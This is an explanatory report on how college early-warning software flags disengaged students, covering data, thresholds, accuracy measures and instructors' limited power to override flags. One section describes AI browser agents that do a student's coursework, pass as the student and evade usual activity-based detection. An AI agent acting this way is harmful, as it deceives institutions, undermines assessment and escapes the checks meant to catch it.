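# Software that flags disengaged students, and why instructors struggle to overrule it

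## What engagement flags are and who receives them

An engagement flag is a mark, colour or alert that labels a student as disengaged or at risk of failing or leaving. Software raises it using data that colleges and universities already record: grades, submitted work, overdue fees, and visits and clicks logged by the learning management system (LMS), the online course site such as Canvas, Moodle or Brightspace. The flag is the visible part of an early-warning system, which collects the data, raises the flags and sends them to staff or students. The aim is to reach students in difficulty in time to help them.

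At the Open University in Britain, software estimates each week whether a student will hand in the next assignment, and tutors can see the result. Hlosta, Herodotou and colleagues (2020), in *Disproved predictions of at-risk students*, interviewed 14 students who submitted their first assignment after the software had predicted, with at least 85 per cent confidence, that they would not. One of them explained, "I downloaded the materials, so I am doing it offline." The course site's logs could not register that work. Four others also worked mostly offline or from outside materials. Only about 5 per cent of the students invited took part, so the sample is a poor guide to how often offline study causes this error.

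Suppose the student's tutor knew about the downloads. Tutors, the Open University's nearest equivalent to instructors, are part-time teachers who hold tutorials, support assessed work and keep in touch with their own group of students. Hlosta and colleagues did not interview tutors about these cases, but the supposition is fair. Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, interviewed 30 tutors at the same university, and 25 of them criticised the predictions. Most of those critics were ready to disregard a prediction in favour of what they knew themselves.

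An instructor who privately disbelieves a flag does not change it. The student's name stays red on the dashboard, and if the system also notifies an adviser or the student, the outreach (the message, call or meeting that follows a flag) still goes ahead. An override is a human decision that replaces the flag's effect by closing the flag, stopping the outreach, correcting the data or changing the label. To make one, an instructor needs to know that the flag exists, and she needs permission to change it, time to do so, and enough confidence in her own judgement to act against the software's output. The override problem is that any of these can be missing. Much of the research on this problem is about advisers, the staff who guide students through a degree and usually do not teach them, so its findings do not always apply to instructors.

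### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many systems use a risk score, which is a model's estimate of a student's chance of failing or leaving. The institution or the vendor picks a threshold, and the software flags every student who scores above it. If the threshold is 50 per cent, a student who scores 72 per cent gets a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more of the students who will fail, but also flags more who will not.

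A false alarm is a flagged student who would have passed or stayed anyway. The student with the downloaded files looks like one, but false alarms can be hard to identify. Two of the 14 students whom Hlosta and colleagues interviewed were repeating a module they had already failed. They handed in the first assignment, so the prediction was wrong, but they then failed the module again. A tutor who had dismissed those two flags would have correctly expected the assignments but missed that the students were at risk of failing. In two other cases, a tutor contacted the student, who then caught up. When a flag prompts help that works, the records afterwards look like those of a false alarm, although the student might well have failed without the help.

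The software can also make the opposite error and fail to flag a student who later fails or leaves. The Open University's model rated one student as very likely to submit work. The student's funding did not arrive in time, the university removed the student from the module, and the student gave up studying. Click data from the course site could not have shown that the loan was late. An instructor who learns of such a problem has no flag to overrule and must raise the concern herself.

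### Alerts raised by hand, by rule and by model

Colleges tend to use "early alert" for three different things. Rework's *Early Alert Systems*, a software vendor's guide, applies the term to reports from teaching staff, predictive analytics, and the tools that route and track the resulting cases. The three need to be considered separately to determine who can overrule what.

Some alerts start with an instructor's concern. According to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*, teaching staff at Northern Arizona University use a system named Grade Performance Status to report concerns about attendance, participation or marks early in the term. The reports go straight to advisers and support offices. Because the software only passes on the instructor's own judgement, she has no reason to disagree with the alert, although she may lose track of it after sending it.

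A fixed rule needs no judgement once somebody has written it. Bushnell University's *Engagement Analytics*, a help page for instructors, describes about the simplest version, in which the instructor filters the class list for students who have been inactive for more than, say, five days, selects them all and sends a message. Johnston (2025) describes plug-ins for Moodle that label students "at risk" from their logins, submissions and forum posts, using limits that the instructor sets. An advantage of such rules is that anyone can check them, because they rely on recorded activity, such as six days without a visit.

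Low recorded activity does not reliably show that a student is disengaged. THE Journal's *Time Spent with Course Content Isn't Biggest LMS Predictor of Student Success* (2016) reported an analysis in which students who spent more than the median time on course content had lower grades. Possible explanations were that students crammed before tests, or that successful students saved the files and read them offline. Flags also depend on which activity the institution counts. The University of Leeds' *Why has a student triggered a Low Digital Activity Notification* tells staff that the university's engagement rating leaves out some activity, including logging in to the course site, so a student who has been online can still appear inactive.

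A predictive model instead compares a student's record with those of earlier students whose results are known, and produces a probability. The Open University's model combines clicks on the course site with previous results, demographic details, the number of modules a student is taking and whether the student is repeating one. An instructor cannot check such a flag by looking up a single fact. One student passing does not prove the model wrong either, since some students with a 70 per cent risk of failing can be expected to pass. But the instructor can add information. Hlosta and colleagues concluded that the model's student data did not include the circumstances that explained its mistaken predictions. A student may well mention some of these circumstances to a tutor, such as a preference for printed books or a period of travelling for work.

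### From Course Signals to vendor platforms

Course Signals, which Purdue University in Indiana had built by 2010, is the archetype of these products. A history of the field on the education-technology blog e-Literate lists its four main predictors from the LMS: logins, submitted assignments, grades and contributions to online discussion. The software compared each with the class average, because a student's silence on a discussion board is not a sign of disengagement if the course doesn't use the board. It then used background data to adjust its sensitivity, so a week without logins counted less against an honours student living on campus than against a student on academic probation living elsewhere.

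The blog post first described a system that emailed students directly. John Fritz, a technology administrator at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, corrected this in a comment, drawing on the account of Kim Arnold, one of the Purdue researchers. Course Signals alerted the instructor, who decided whether to show the student a red, yellow or green signal. The post's author accepted the correction and thought it an important one. So the prototype gave instructors a switch between the prediction and the student, which is the very thing the override problem is about. It had a cost. Instructors varied widely in whether and when they used the switch, and Purdue lost some of its ability to test which messages worked. (Purdue's later claim that the benefits lasted into subsequent courses is in dispute.)

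Companies copied the analytics more closely than the arrangements around them. Blackboard, D2L, Hobsons, Civitas, EAB and HelioCampus all released early-warning products. Blackboard's first version gave the risk information to instructors and left them to decide what to do next. According to e-Literate, a university can get its IT staff, researchers and tutoring centre to work together, while a vendor can only pass information to whoever seems best placed to act. EAB now sells Navigate360, and Rework's guide also lists Starfish, another widely known alert platform, under EAB's name.

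The main British example was developed at the Open University, which piloted its model in spring 2014 on two introductory modules with about 1,500 and 3,000 students. By 2020 the university had extended it to tutors across its undergraduate modules. Tutors see a traffic light beside each student's name: red for a student predicted not to submit the next assignment, amber for one who will probably not submit it, and green for one who is expected to. Olney and colleagues report that 52 of the 58 tutors with access in 2015–16 opened the predictions. By 2018–19 the university had given access to 3,491 tutors, but only a third of them looked at the predictions.

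The newest systems try to reach students more directly. Austin Community College in Texas is introducing a platform for about 46,000 students this autumn, with an $875,000 grant from a local foundation. In *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026), its chancellor says the goal is for students to get a notification when a grade is entered and be able to book tutoring at once.

### How common the systems are

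There seems to be no recent count of institutions that use engagement flags, and the closest surveys measure slightly different things. In Campus Technology's *Most Colleges and Universities Have Changed Org Structure to Support Student Success* (2017), 60 per cent of respondents said they used automation for alerts and action plans for at-risk students, but only 37 per cent said they used data and analytics in student-success work, so many of those alerts probably came from fixed rules or staff reports. In 2020 EDUCAUSE, the association for technology in higher education, found that 24 per cent of institutions were planning to deploy a student-success analytics system such as predictive modelling.

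Vyse (2025), in *Sustaining Change*, reports a survey of 874 American administrators and teaching staff that the *Chronicle of Higher Education* ran in February 2025. Thirty per cent named predictive analytics as something that had benefited students at their institution. This figure measures approval, since it leaves out respondents whose college had the software but saw no benefit from it. Thirty-nine per cent of administrators wanted predictive analytics expanded, compared with 23 per cent of teaching staff. The consultancy RNL (2025) lists early-alert systems among the most widely used student-success practices at two-year colleges. Together, the surveys suggest that alerts of some sort are common in American higher education and that model-based flags are less common, though how much less is hard to say.

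### Why colleges buy them

Money is the most direct reason. Roughly one in three American undergraduates who begin a bachelor's degree do not finish within six years, according to *When AI Flags a Student in Trouble*, a July 2026 article in The EDU Ledger, and colleges lose tuition revenue with each student who leaves. Georgia State University is the institution that other colleges study most often. Timothy Renick, who directs its National Institute for Student Success, told Vyse that the university graduates 3,500 more students a year than it did a decade ago, which brings in an additional $80 million a year in gross revenue. That is about $23,000 for each extra graduate.

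Governments have also pressed universities to retain students. Vyse recounts that American colleges took up retention as an institutional duty in the late 2000s and early 2010s, when low graduation rates had become a national concern and governments were demanding more accountability. Falling enrolment after the 2008 recession made keeping students more urgent. British universities report detailed metrics to a regulator, the Office for Students. Renick says that the early adopters of data-led support raised their graduation rates by 16 percentage points over 15 years, compared with an average of 6 points at public four-year institutions. His institute promotes these methods, and colleges that adopted them often reorganised advising and financial aid too, so the comparison cannot isolate the software's effect.

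Colleges are also short of advisers. A single adviser at a large public university may have 400 students or more. Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), which surveyed more than 825 American institutions, found that staffing shortages were pushing over 70 per cent of large and public institutions to raise caseloads further, even though high caseloads were already the top barrier to effective advising. An adviser with that many students cannot monitor them all and needs a way to choose whom to call. Georgia State's institute told EdTech Magazine (2026) that analytics are "much more cost effective than hiring hundreds of new staff".

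### Why the flag often goes to someone else

It makes sense for a college to send the flags to its advisers if it bought the software to help them handle more students. Georgia State's system triggers more than 100,000 alerts a year, and each goes first to the student's assigned adviser, who decides whether to call, meet with or text the student, or send a routine email. Renick, describing the system to The EDU Ledger, did not mention any role for instructors in that decision.

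Published accounts differ on what triggers Georgia State's alerts. Insight Into Academia mentions "tens of thousands" of alerts and lists less frequent LMS logins among the triggers. Renick says the alerts use no data on campus behaviour, and The EDU Ledger lists the inputs as majors, credit hours, grades, academic progress and eligibility for financial aid. Renick runs the institute, so his account is safer to rely on. It also helps explain why the alerts go to advisers. No single course instructor can see or solve the problem when a student is about to run out of financial aid, whereas an adviser follows the student across courses and terms.

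Instructors' attitudes also played some part. Renick recalls that the idea of using predictions to approach students early once met "a fair amount of hostility", because many instructors thought students should learn to notice their own problems and ask for help. He believes this resistance has largely faded.

Privacy is a harder problem. A model may draw on facts that an instructor has no right to see, such as a student's disability. e-Literate suggests treating the result like a credit score. Authorised staff could inspect the underlying data and check that the model works, while the instructor would learn only that the student is at increased risk. This would protect the student's privacy and still let the instructor receive a flag. But she could not examine the reasons for it, so if it contradicted what she saw in class, she could not tell whether the model was wrong or had picked up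 something the student never told her.

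## How a student's records become a flag

To judge whether a flag is wrong, an instructor needs to know which records it came from and what the software did with them. The steps are similar in most systems. The college collects records, and software turns them into features, which are numbers such as the days since a student's last login. A rule or a model combines the features into a score, a threshold divides the students into groups by score, and the dashboard shows the result as a colour or an alert. People make choices at every step, and the dashboard shows few of them.

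### From records to features

*Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (Phiri, Chaibela and colleagues, 2026) describes the early steps in unusual detail. The researchers built a model for a first-year computing course at the University of Zambia, using four sets of records on 284 students. The student information system supplied age, gender, course load and who was paying the fees. Students reported their computing experience in a survey, spreadsheets held their marks, and Moodle's log held 17,870 lines of activity. Other colleges also use records of attendance or overdue fees.

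One sample log line records that an instructor opened the course page at 8.41 on a morning in May 2021, but it does not show whether anyone read the page. From thousands of such lines, the researchers computed whether each student had any recorded activity, how many different days the student was active, and how many times the student visited forums, files and other parts of the site.

They also combined the early marks into one feature, which they call academic momentum:

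M = 0.1Q₁ + 0.15Q₂ + 0.2Q₃ + 0.55T₁

Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are a student's percentages on the first three quizzes, and T₁ is the percentage on the first test. A student with 60, 50 and 40 on the quizzes and 50 on the test has an M of 49. The researchers set the weights with the course instructor, reasoning that later quizzes cover harder material and that the test combines several weeks of work. The model therefore contains one instructor's judgement, which a colleague who took over the course might not know.

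The software must also use only the records that would have existed on the date of the prediction. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) gives the example of a flag on day 14, for which the software must discard everything recorded after that day before it computes any totals. Developers work from the complete records of past students, so they can easily include later submissions in "early" features, and the model then looks far better in tests than it will in use. Phiri and colleagues say that their system can detect most at-risk students by the fifth week, but their Moodle features cover activity over a semester or a full year, much more than a real system would have in week five.

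### A rule-based score, worked through

*Beyond Compliance* (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026) proposes LEAGUE, a framework for reviewing how universities use student data, and illustrates it with an imagined early-alert system. Each week the system gives first-year students a score from 0 to 100 based on four indicators, and any student who scores 60 or more appears on an adviser's dashboard. The University of Adelaide's *Early Warning Instrument User Guide*, an undated document that describes a pilot, contains a real set of rules.

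| | Varadaraju and Vijayakumar's example | University of Adelaide pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | None for seven days | None in the course in the previous week |
| Missing work | Two assignments | Any assignment past its due date |
| Marks | Course average below 70% | Current score below 55% |
| Attendance | Below 75% | No rule |
| Activity compared with classmates | No rule | Bottom 10% of the class |
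| Earlier record | No rule | Grade point average below 3.0; repeated enrolment in the course within three years; a progress flag from the university's support team |
| Result | Score from 0 to 100, with a flag at 60 | Percentage of the seven factors triggered |

Varadaraju and Vijayakumar do not say how much each indicator adds to the score, so the weights here are invented: 20 points for no recent login, 30 for missing assignments, 20 for low attendance and 30 for a low average.

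For example, a student has handed in six of the eight assignments due so far, with an average of 88 per cent, and his instructor has agreed to accept the other two late. He logged in yesterday and has attended 90 per cent of his classes. If the gradebook counts the two missing assignments as zeros, his average drops to 66 per cent. His score is then 60, with 30 points for missing work and 30 for a low average, and the system flags him. If the gradebook leaves them blank, his average stays at 88 per cent, his score is 30 and the system doesn't flag him.

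His flag therefore depends on a gradebook setting and an extension that only his instructor may know about. It also depends on the weights. If each indicator were worth 25 points, the zeros would give him a score of 50 and he would not be flagged. The cut-offs are also coarse, because an average of 69 per cent adds the same 30 points as an average of 20 per cent.

Under Adelaide's rules, the same student would trigger one factor out of seven, or 14 per cent, if his earlier record was sound and his activity was not in the bottom tenth. All seven factors count equally, so a week without a login adds as much as a failing score. According to the guide, students commonly trigger a factor at some point, which is why the dashboard shows the percentage. The guide doesn't give a percentage at which staff should act. A separate tab lists students' contacts with support services, including requests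 for extensions, so staff who looked there might find the explanation for the overdue work.

### What a model does differently

A predictive model gets its weights from the records of past students. Logistic regression is one of the simplest methods, and it uses this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability that the student will fail. The symbols x₁ to xₖ are the student's k features, such as missing assignments or average mark. Each feature has a weight, b₁ to bₖ, which is positive if the feature raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. The starting value b₀ is the value of z when every feature is zero, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The sum z can be any number, and the formula converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. When z is 0, the probability is 50 per cent.

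With invented weights, the sum might be:

z = 1.5 + 0.1 × (days since login) + 0.7 × (missing assignments) − 0.05 × (average mark)

For the student with the extension, the gradebook shows one day since login, two missing assignments and an average of 66. That gives z = 1.5 + 0.1 + 1.4 − 3.3 = −0.3, and a risk of 43 per cent. If somebody corrects the record to show no missing work and an average of 88, z falls to −2.8 and the risk to 6 per cent. At a threshold of 40 per cent, the correction removes the flag.

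To find the weights, developers start with students whose results they already know. They label each one, say 1 for failing and 0 for passing, and the training software searches for the weights that make those results most probable. The software then applies the weights to current students. This works only if the current students and course resemble the earlier ones.

A decision tree divides past students into groups. It might first separate those who submitted the first assignment from those who did not, and then divide the second group by the number of days they were active. The share of students who failed in each final group becomes the risk estimate. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each built from a different random sample of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to reduce the errors of those before them. These tree ensembles can pick up patterns that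 a weighted sum misses unless a developer adds them by hand. In the Zambian course, the students with the least Moodle activity mostly failed, but so did a small group with the most, which means a single weight on activity would get one of those groups wrong.

Whether the extra complexity helps seems to depend on the amount of data. Lê and colleagues compared ten methods on 32,593 records of Open University students and found that random forests ranked students best in the first two weeks and gradient boosting did from the third week on. Phiri and colleagues had only 284 students and got better results from logistic regression than from any tree-based method, which they attributed to the small sample.

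Tree ensembles are also harder to explain, because they have no short list of weights to read. Developers often explain them with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Phiri and colleagues recommended the logistic regression but ran SHAP on XGBoost, a tree ensemble that was the least accurate of their seven models. An instructor who read those explanations would learn about a different model from the one producing the flags.

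Flags depend on different data as a course progresses. In Lê and colleagues' gradient-boosting model, total clicks accounted for about 57 per cent of the importance of all features after one week. By the eighth week, the average mark was the most important feature, at about 62 per cent. (The data do not show when students received their marks, so the researchers optimistically assumed that each mark was available as soon as the student submitted the work.) An early flag therefore mostly reflects clicks, and an instructor has more reason to question it than one raised after two months, when the model can use marks.

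### What counts as failure

A model learns to predict whatever outcome its developers chose as the label. The Open University's own system predicts only whether a student will make the next submission, but Lê and colleagues used the university's past records to predict the final result. They labelled everyone who failed or withdrew as unsuccessful, which came to 52.8 per cent of the records. A student who withdrew to start a new job therefore has the same label as one who took every assessment and failed.

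Phiri and colleagues counted a student as failing if the final exam mark was below 45 per cent, although the exam is worth only half of the course. They also left out students who had no exam mark, so the model learned nothing from them. The course's overall failure rate does include people who never sat the exam, and they may well have been the most disengaged.

Transfers are also difficult to label. Suppose a two-year college trains a model to predict which students will still be enrolled next autumn. A student who moves to a university to finish a bachelor's degree counts as having left, even if she always planned to. The model learns the features of students who transfer, which may include good marks and a full course load, and then flags current students who resemble them. An instructor might correctly object that one of these students is doing very well, but the prediction that the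 student will leave could also be correct. The college could relabel transfers as successes, but first it would have to find out where its former students went.

### Where the threshold falls

In Varadaraju and Vijayakumar's example, advisers must contact each flagged student within 48 hours. They warn that lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 could drastically increase the number of flags and therefore the advisers' workload. With the invented weights above, six of the 16 possible combinations of indicators reach 60, and 11 reach 40. The student who has not logged in for a week and has missed a third of her classes, but whose work is complete and good, is flagged at 40 but not at 60.

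A college could base its threshold on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose it judges that missing a student who goes on to fail is four times as bad as contacting one who would have passed. If the scores are accurate and contact helps, contact is worthwhile whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the student's probability of failing. This means contacting any student whose risk is above 20 per cent. Phiri and colleagues recommended a threshold of 0.5 because it is the standard setting and gave the highest overall accuracy. They did weigh the two errors when they judged the resulting false alarms acceptable, since offering help to a student who does not need it has little downside. That argument is fair for one course but weaker for an adviser with 400 students.

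The threshold can depend much more on staff time than on students' need. If 300 students score above 20 per cent and the advisers can make 100 calls a week, the simplest solution is to flag the students with the 100 highest scores. The threshold is then the hundredth-highest score. A student with a 45 per cent risk might get a flag in a quiet week and lose it after midterms, when others are doing worse, even though her own record hasn't changed. Colleges seldom publish their thresholds, so it is hard to know how many do this.

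Adelaide's activity factor is also based on rank. In a class of 200, about 20 students will be in the bottom tenth for activity even if everyone is working hard. If half the class stops logging in, the factor still picks out only about 20, although the separate rule on logins should catch the rest.

The colour on the dashboard leaves out most of the detail in a student's records. With one threshold at 60, a student who scores 61 gets the same colour as one who scores 95, but a different colour from one who scores 59.

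### Why low activity is not the same as disengagement

None of these steps measures engagement directly. Education researchers usually divide engagement into behaviour, such as attending and doing the work; emotion, such as interest or boredom; and thought, meaning the effort a student puts into understanding the material. A log covers only part of the behaviour. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) relies on such logs but notes that they mainly capture observable activity. A paper in *Studies in Higher Education* concludes that participation data capture "only a narrow slice of learning activity", according to Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data ‘complex and contested’*.

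Activity can still help predict results. Lê and colleagues note that students who stay off the course site for long periods often withdraw or fail. But the word "disengaged" describes a student's state of mind, while the flag is based only on a resemblance between the student's record and those of others who failed. An instructor may have good evidence that the student is engaged but no evidence against that resemblance.

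Offline study is the best-documented reason that logged activity can differ from actual study, as the Open University interviews showed. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar also cite shared devices, long commutes and unreliable internet connections. If two students work through a reading together on one laptop, the activity is logged only under the account that is open. In the Zambian study, which had only 29 participants, more than three-quarters of the students surveyed said that lacking a computer affected their performance. For these students, inactivity on Moodle may reflect a lack of equipment.

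Assistive technology can have a similar effect. A student with a visual impairment might download a chapter once and have software read it aloud several times, but the log would show only one download. A parent who does a week's work on Sunday because of caring duties has one active day, while a classmate who spreads the same work over the week has five. Lê and colleagues' models include the number of active days, so the two students could receive different scores for the same amount of study.

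The number of clicks also depends on how the instructor designs the course. A week's reading produces one click if she uploads it as a single file and 20 if she divides it into 20 web pages. A course that relies on a printed textbook may produce hardly any. Comparing students only with their classmates, as Course Signals did and Adelaide does for activity, helps account for these differences between courses, but it doesn't help a student who studies differently from the rest of the class.

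High activity is no easier to interpret. Phiri and colleagues suggest that the very active students who failed were showing "obsessive but unproductive engagement", such as repeatedly checking their grades. But the students might equally have been working hard on material they found difficult. The count of active days doesn't show which explanation is right, though an instructor who had talked to the students could probably tell.

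### AI agents that do the coursework

A student can now appear active while doing nothing. By late 2025, educators had shown that AI browser agents, which operate websites on a person's behalf, could do coursework. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a guidance page for staff, describes several demonstrations, including one by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. In November 2025, California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* warned that agents could log in with a student's credentials, view the course materials and submit work that mostly looks human.

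Some companies have marketed AI agents to students as a way to get coursework done. The Modern Language Association's *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026) describes the outrage over one such agent, Einstein, which its makers pitched as a way to complete tasks in the LMS. Einstein had closed by April 2026, according to the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026), but general-purpose agents can do the same work. *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, an August 2026 New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, describes agents that watch recorded lectures, take tests and discuss the reading with classmates.

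An agent that logs in every day and submits passable work for a student removes three of the four indicators in Varadaraju and Vijayakumar's example. Only low attendance remains, which is worth 20 points under the example's invented weights, and a self-paced online course may not record attendance at all. The student could have learned nothing and still be well below the threshold for a flag. Models trained on students from before such agents existed will also predict from the agent's clicks that the student is likely to pass.

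How often this happens is unknown. The demonstrations establish that agents can do the work, and the instructors in the New York Times report mostly describe suspicions based on students' writing. Bozkurt, Crompton and Kurban (2026), in *The Devil is in the Det[ai]ls*, named the phenomenon the "ghost student", but their paper is conceptual and has no data on how common it is.

LMS companies disagree about whether colleges can detect AI agents. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) argues that no LMS company can do so reliably on its own, since an agent uses the student's account and its actions "look identical to normal student activity". Goodman (2026) replies in *Field Notes*, a post on Moodle's website, that colleges can detect agents if the site collects more than the standard logs. She promotes a Moodle partner's plug-in that also records how a user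 writes and moves around the site, but she gives no error rates for it.

Independent evidence gives Moodle's position some support. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared people with seven AI browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the people. The researchers' method identified all seven agents, while bot detection from the web-security company Cloudflare caught one. The test did not involve coursework, and agents may learn to imitate people better. Still, the results suggest that Blackboard is right about ordinary logs but too pessimistic about what more detailed data could show.

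Collecting those data would require monitoring students much more closely. It might also create new false alarms, since a student who dictates her essays or navigates with assistive software also types and scrolls differently from most people. Blackboard would prefer the agents to identify themselves by attaching a cryptographic signature to every request they send to a website. The AI companies would have to cooperate, and so far they have resisted. Perplexity, whose AI browser is popular with students, told the New York Times that requiring agents to identify themselves would put students' privacy and security at risk.

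## How accurate the flags are

Suppose a college has 1,000 first-year students and 150 of them will leave. Its early-warning system flags 80 per cent of those 150 and correctly leaves 80 per cent of the other 850 unflagged. In this invented example, the system flags 120 students who will leave and 170 who will stay, and misses 30 who will leave.

Recall is the share of departing students that the system flags, which here is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged students who leave, which is 120 out of 290, or 41 per cent. Most of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the system is right about 80 per cent of both those who leave and those who stay. Far more students stay than leave, so the 170 students it wrongly flags (20 per cent of 850) outnumber the 120 it correctly flags.

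The flags are still informative. Only 30 of the 710 unflagged students leave, about 4 per cent, so a flagged student is roughly ten times as likely to leave as an unflagged one. An instructor who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 59 per cent of the time but would miss 120 students who were about to leave. To do better, she has to know something about the particular student.

Precision also depends on the share of students who leave. If 400 of the 1,000 students were going to leave, the same system would raise 320 correct flags and 120 false alarms, and its precision would be 73 per cent. A precision figure from one college is therefore a poor guide to the system's precision at a college with a different dropout rate.

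Overall accuracy is the share of all students, flagged or not, whom the system classified correctly. In the first example it is 80 per cent (120 correct flags plus 680 correctly cleared students). A system that flagged nobody would be right about all 850 students who stay, so it would be 85 per cent accurate but useless, because it would miss every student who leaves. The fewer students leave, the more accurate such a system would be.

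Researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen student who leaves has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who stays. Say two students leave, with scores of 70 and 40, and three stay, with scores of 50, 30 and 20. There are six ways to pair a student who leaves with one who stays, and the student who leaves has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as strong.

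The AUC measures only the ranking, so it does not depend on the threshold, and an instructor cannot work out from it how many of the flags on her list are wrong. It also does not measure calibration, the agreement between scores and outcomes. If a model's scores were perfectly calibrated and then all halved, the AUC would stay the same, but 40 per cent of the students with a new score of 20 per cent would leave.

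### Moving the threshold

The table shows what happens in the invented example when the college moves the threshold.

| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed students | Recall | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 68 | 60 | 60% | 57% | 87% |
| Original | 120 | 170 | 30 | 80% | 41% | 80% |
| Lower | 135 | 340 | 15 | 90% | 28% | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from its original level finds 15 more students who will leave but adds 170 false alarms. Raising it instead removes 102 false alarms but misses 30 more students who will leave. The highest of the three thresholds has the best overall accuracy, so a college that chose by accuracy alone would pick the setting that misses the most students.

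Vendors rarely publish figures like these, but EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020), written for one client university, contains a real example. The model predicts whether a student will return the next term. The report shows what share of non-returning students the university would have reached by contacting the riskiest 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of all students, and compares this with contacting the students with the lowest grades. It does not give the model's precision, but readers can estimate it because the figures imply that about a quarter of the students did not return.

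| Share of all students contacted | Share of leavers reached, EAB's model | Share of leavers reached, grades alone | Approximate precision, EAB's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9% | 70% |
| 10% | 25% | 16% | 65% |
| 25% | 47% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% | 40% |

The model's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.67 for grades alone, so it helps an adviser decide whom to call first. EAB also told the university that it could use the model "confidently" to assess individual students. That claim is harder to accept, because if the university had contacted a quarter of its students, about half of those contacted would have returned anyway, and it would have missed more than half of the students who left.

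### How much accuracy is left without leakage

Leakage occurs when a model uses information from after the prediction date. Lê and colleagues excluded all such information from their study, which used records from 22 runs of seven Open University modules. At the end of each of the first eight weeks, they trained their models on 80 per cent of the records and tested them on the other 20 per cent, repeating this with five different random splits. The table shows the results for the best model each week.

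| End of week | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.715 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.821 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 0.828 | 0.168 |
| 7 | 0.841 | 0.162 |
| 8 | 0.860 | 0.151 |

The researchers then put the leakage back in on purpose. At the end of week one, the AUC of the random forest rose from 0.715 to 0.967, and gradient boosting reached 0.970. Adding only later submissions and marks raised the random forest to 0.962, so they accounted for nearly all of its gain. The random forest ranked about 28 in every 100 pairs of students the wrong way round without the leakage, and only about three with it. A college told that a model has an AUC of 0.97 in the first week of a course should ask which records went into it.

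The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Giving every student in this dataset the average risk of 52.8 per cent would score about 0.249, so the first week's 0.213 is only a modest improvement. The largest gain in AUC came in week three. An instructor who waits until then gets noticeably better flags but has less time to act on them.

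Even the figures without leakage may be somewhat optimistic. Lê and colleagues split the records at random, so the models trained on students from the same course runs as the students they were tested on. A real system has to use last year's students to predict this year's. The researchers also don't mention removing students who had already withdrawn by a given week, and those students are easy to identify as ones who will not pass.

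### Why 96 per cent accuracy can mislead

The Zambian computing study has modest but more believable results. Phiri and colleagues report that their logistic regression identified 87 per cent of failing students and wrongly flagged 41 per cent of those who passed. They give its overall accuracy as 72 per cent in some parts of the paper and 74.7 per cent in others.

If those rates held for all 284 students, 98 of whom failed, the model would flag 85 students correctly, raise 76 false alarms and miss 13 students. Its precision would be 53 per cent and its accuracy about 69 per cent, both slightly lower than the paper's own figures. Flagging nobody would have been 65.5 per cent accurate, so the model looks barely worth having if judged by accuracy alone, but its recall is high enough to find most of the students who need help. The test group had fewer than 90 students, so all of these percentages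 are uncertain.

Phiri and colleagues contrast their result with the 96 per cent accuracy reported in a 2024 study by Esmael Ahmed. Drawing on earlier reviews, they argue that such figures often come from balanced datasets, or from using the standard threshold of 0.5 without checking recall. One of those reviews found that only 21 per cent of studies had dealt with the imbalance between the numbers of passing and failing students.

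A balanced dataset has equal numbers of passing and failing students, usually because the researchers removed some passes or generated artificial fails. Suppose a model correctly classifies 96 per cent of each group. In a real course of 1,000 students where 4 per cent fail, it would catch 38 of the 40 failing students but also flag 38 of the 960 who pass, so half of its flags would be wrong. In an unbalanced dataset where 4 per cent of students fail, a model can be 96 per cent accurate without flagging anyone.

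Phiri and colleagues are right that the accuracy figure alone cannot rule out either fault in Ahmed's result, though they do not show that it has one. They balanced their own training data with artificial examples but tested the model on real students, which is the better method. Balancing the training data usually makes the risk scores too high, however, so an instructor should not take a score of 50 per cent from such a model as an even chance of failing.

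A high accuracy figure can also measure something other than how well a model predicts who will leave. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) reports 94.9 per cent accuracy using only records from the first year and a half of study, but its model sorts students into 13 types of trajectory. The researchers also removed from the training data any students who did not fit one of the types, though advisers still have to work with such students.

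### Equally accurate models flag different students

In *Big Data on Campus* (Education Next, 2021), Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman, Zachary Mabel and Yifeng Song compared six kinds of model on the records of 331,254 Virginia community college students. The students enrolled between 2007 and 2012, and the models predicted whether each would earn a credential within six years. About 34 per cent of the students earned one in that time.

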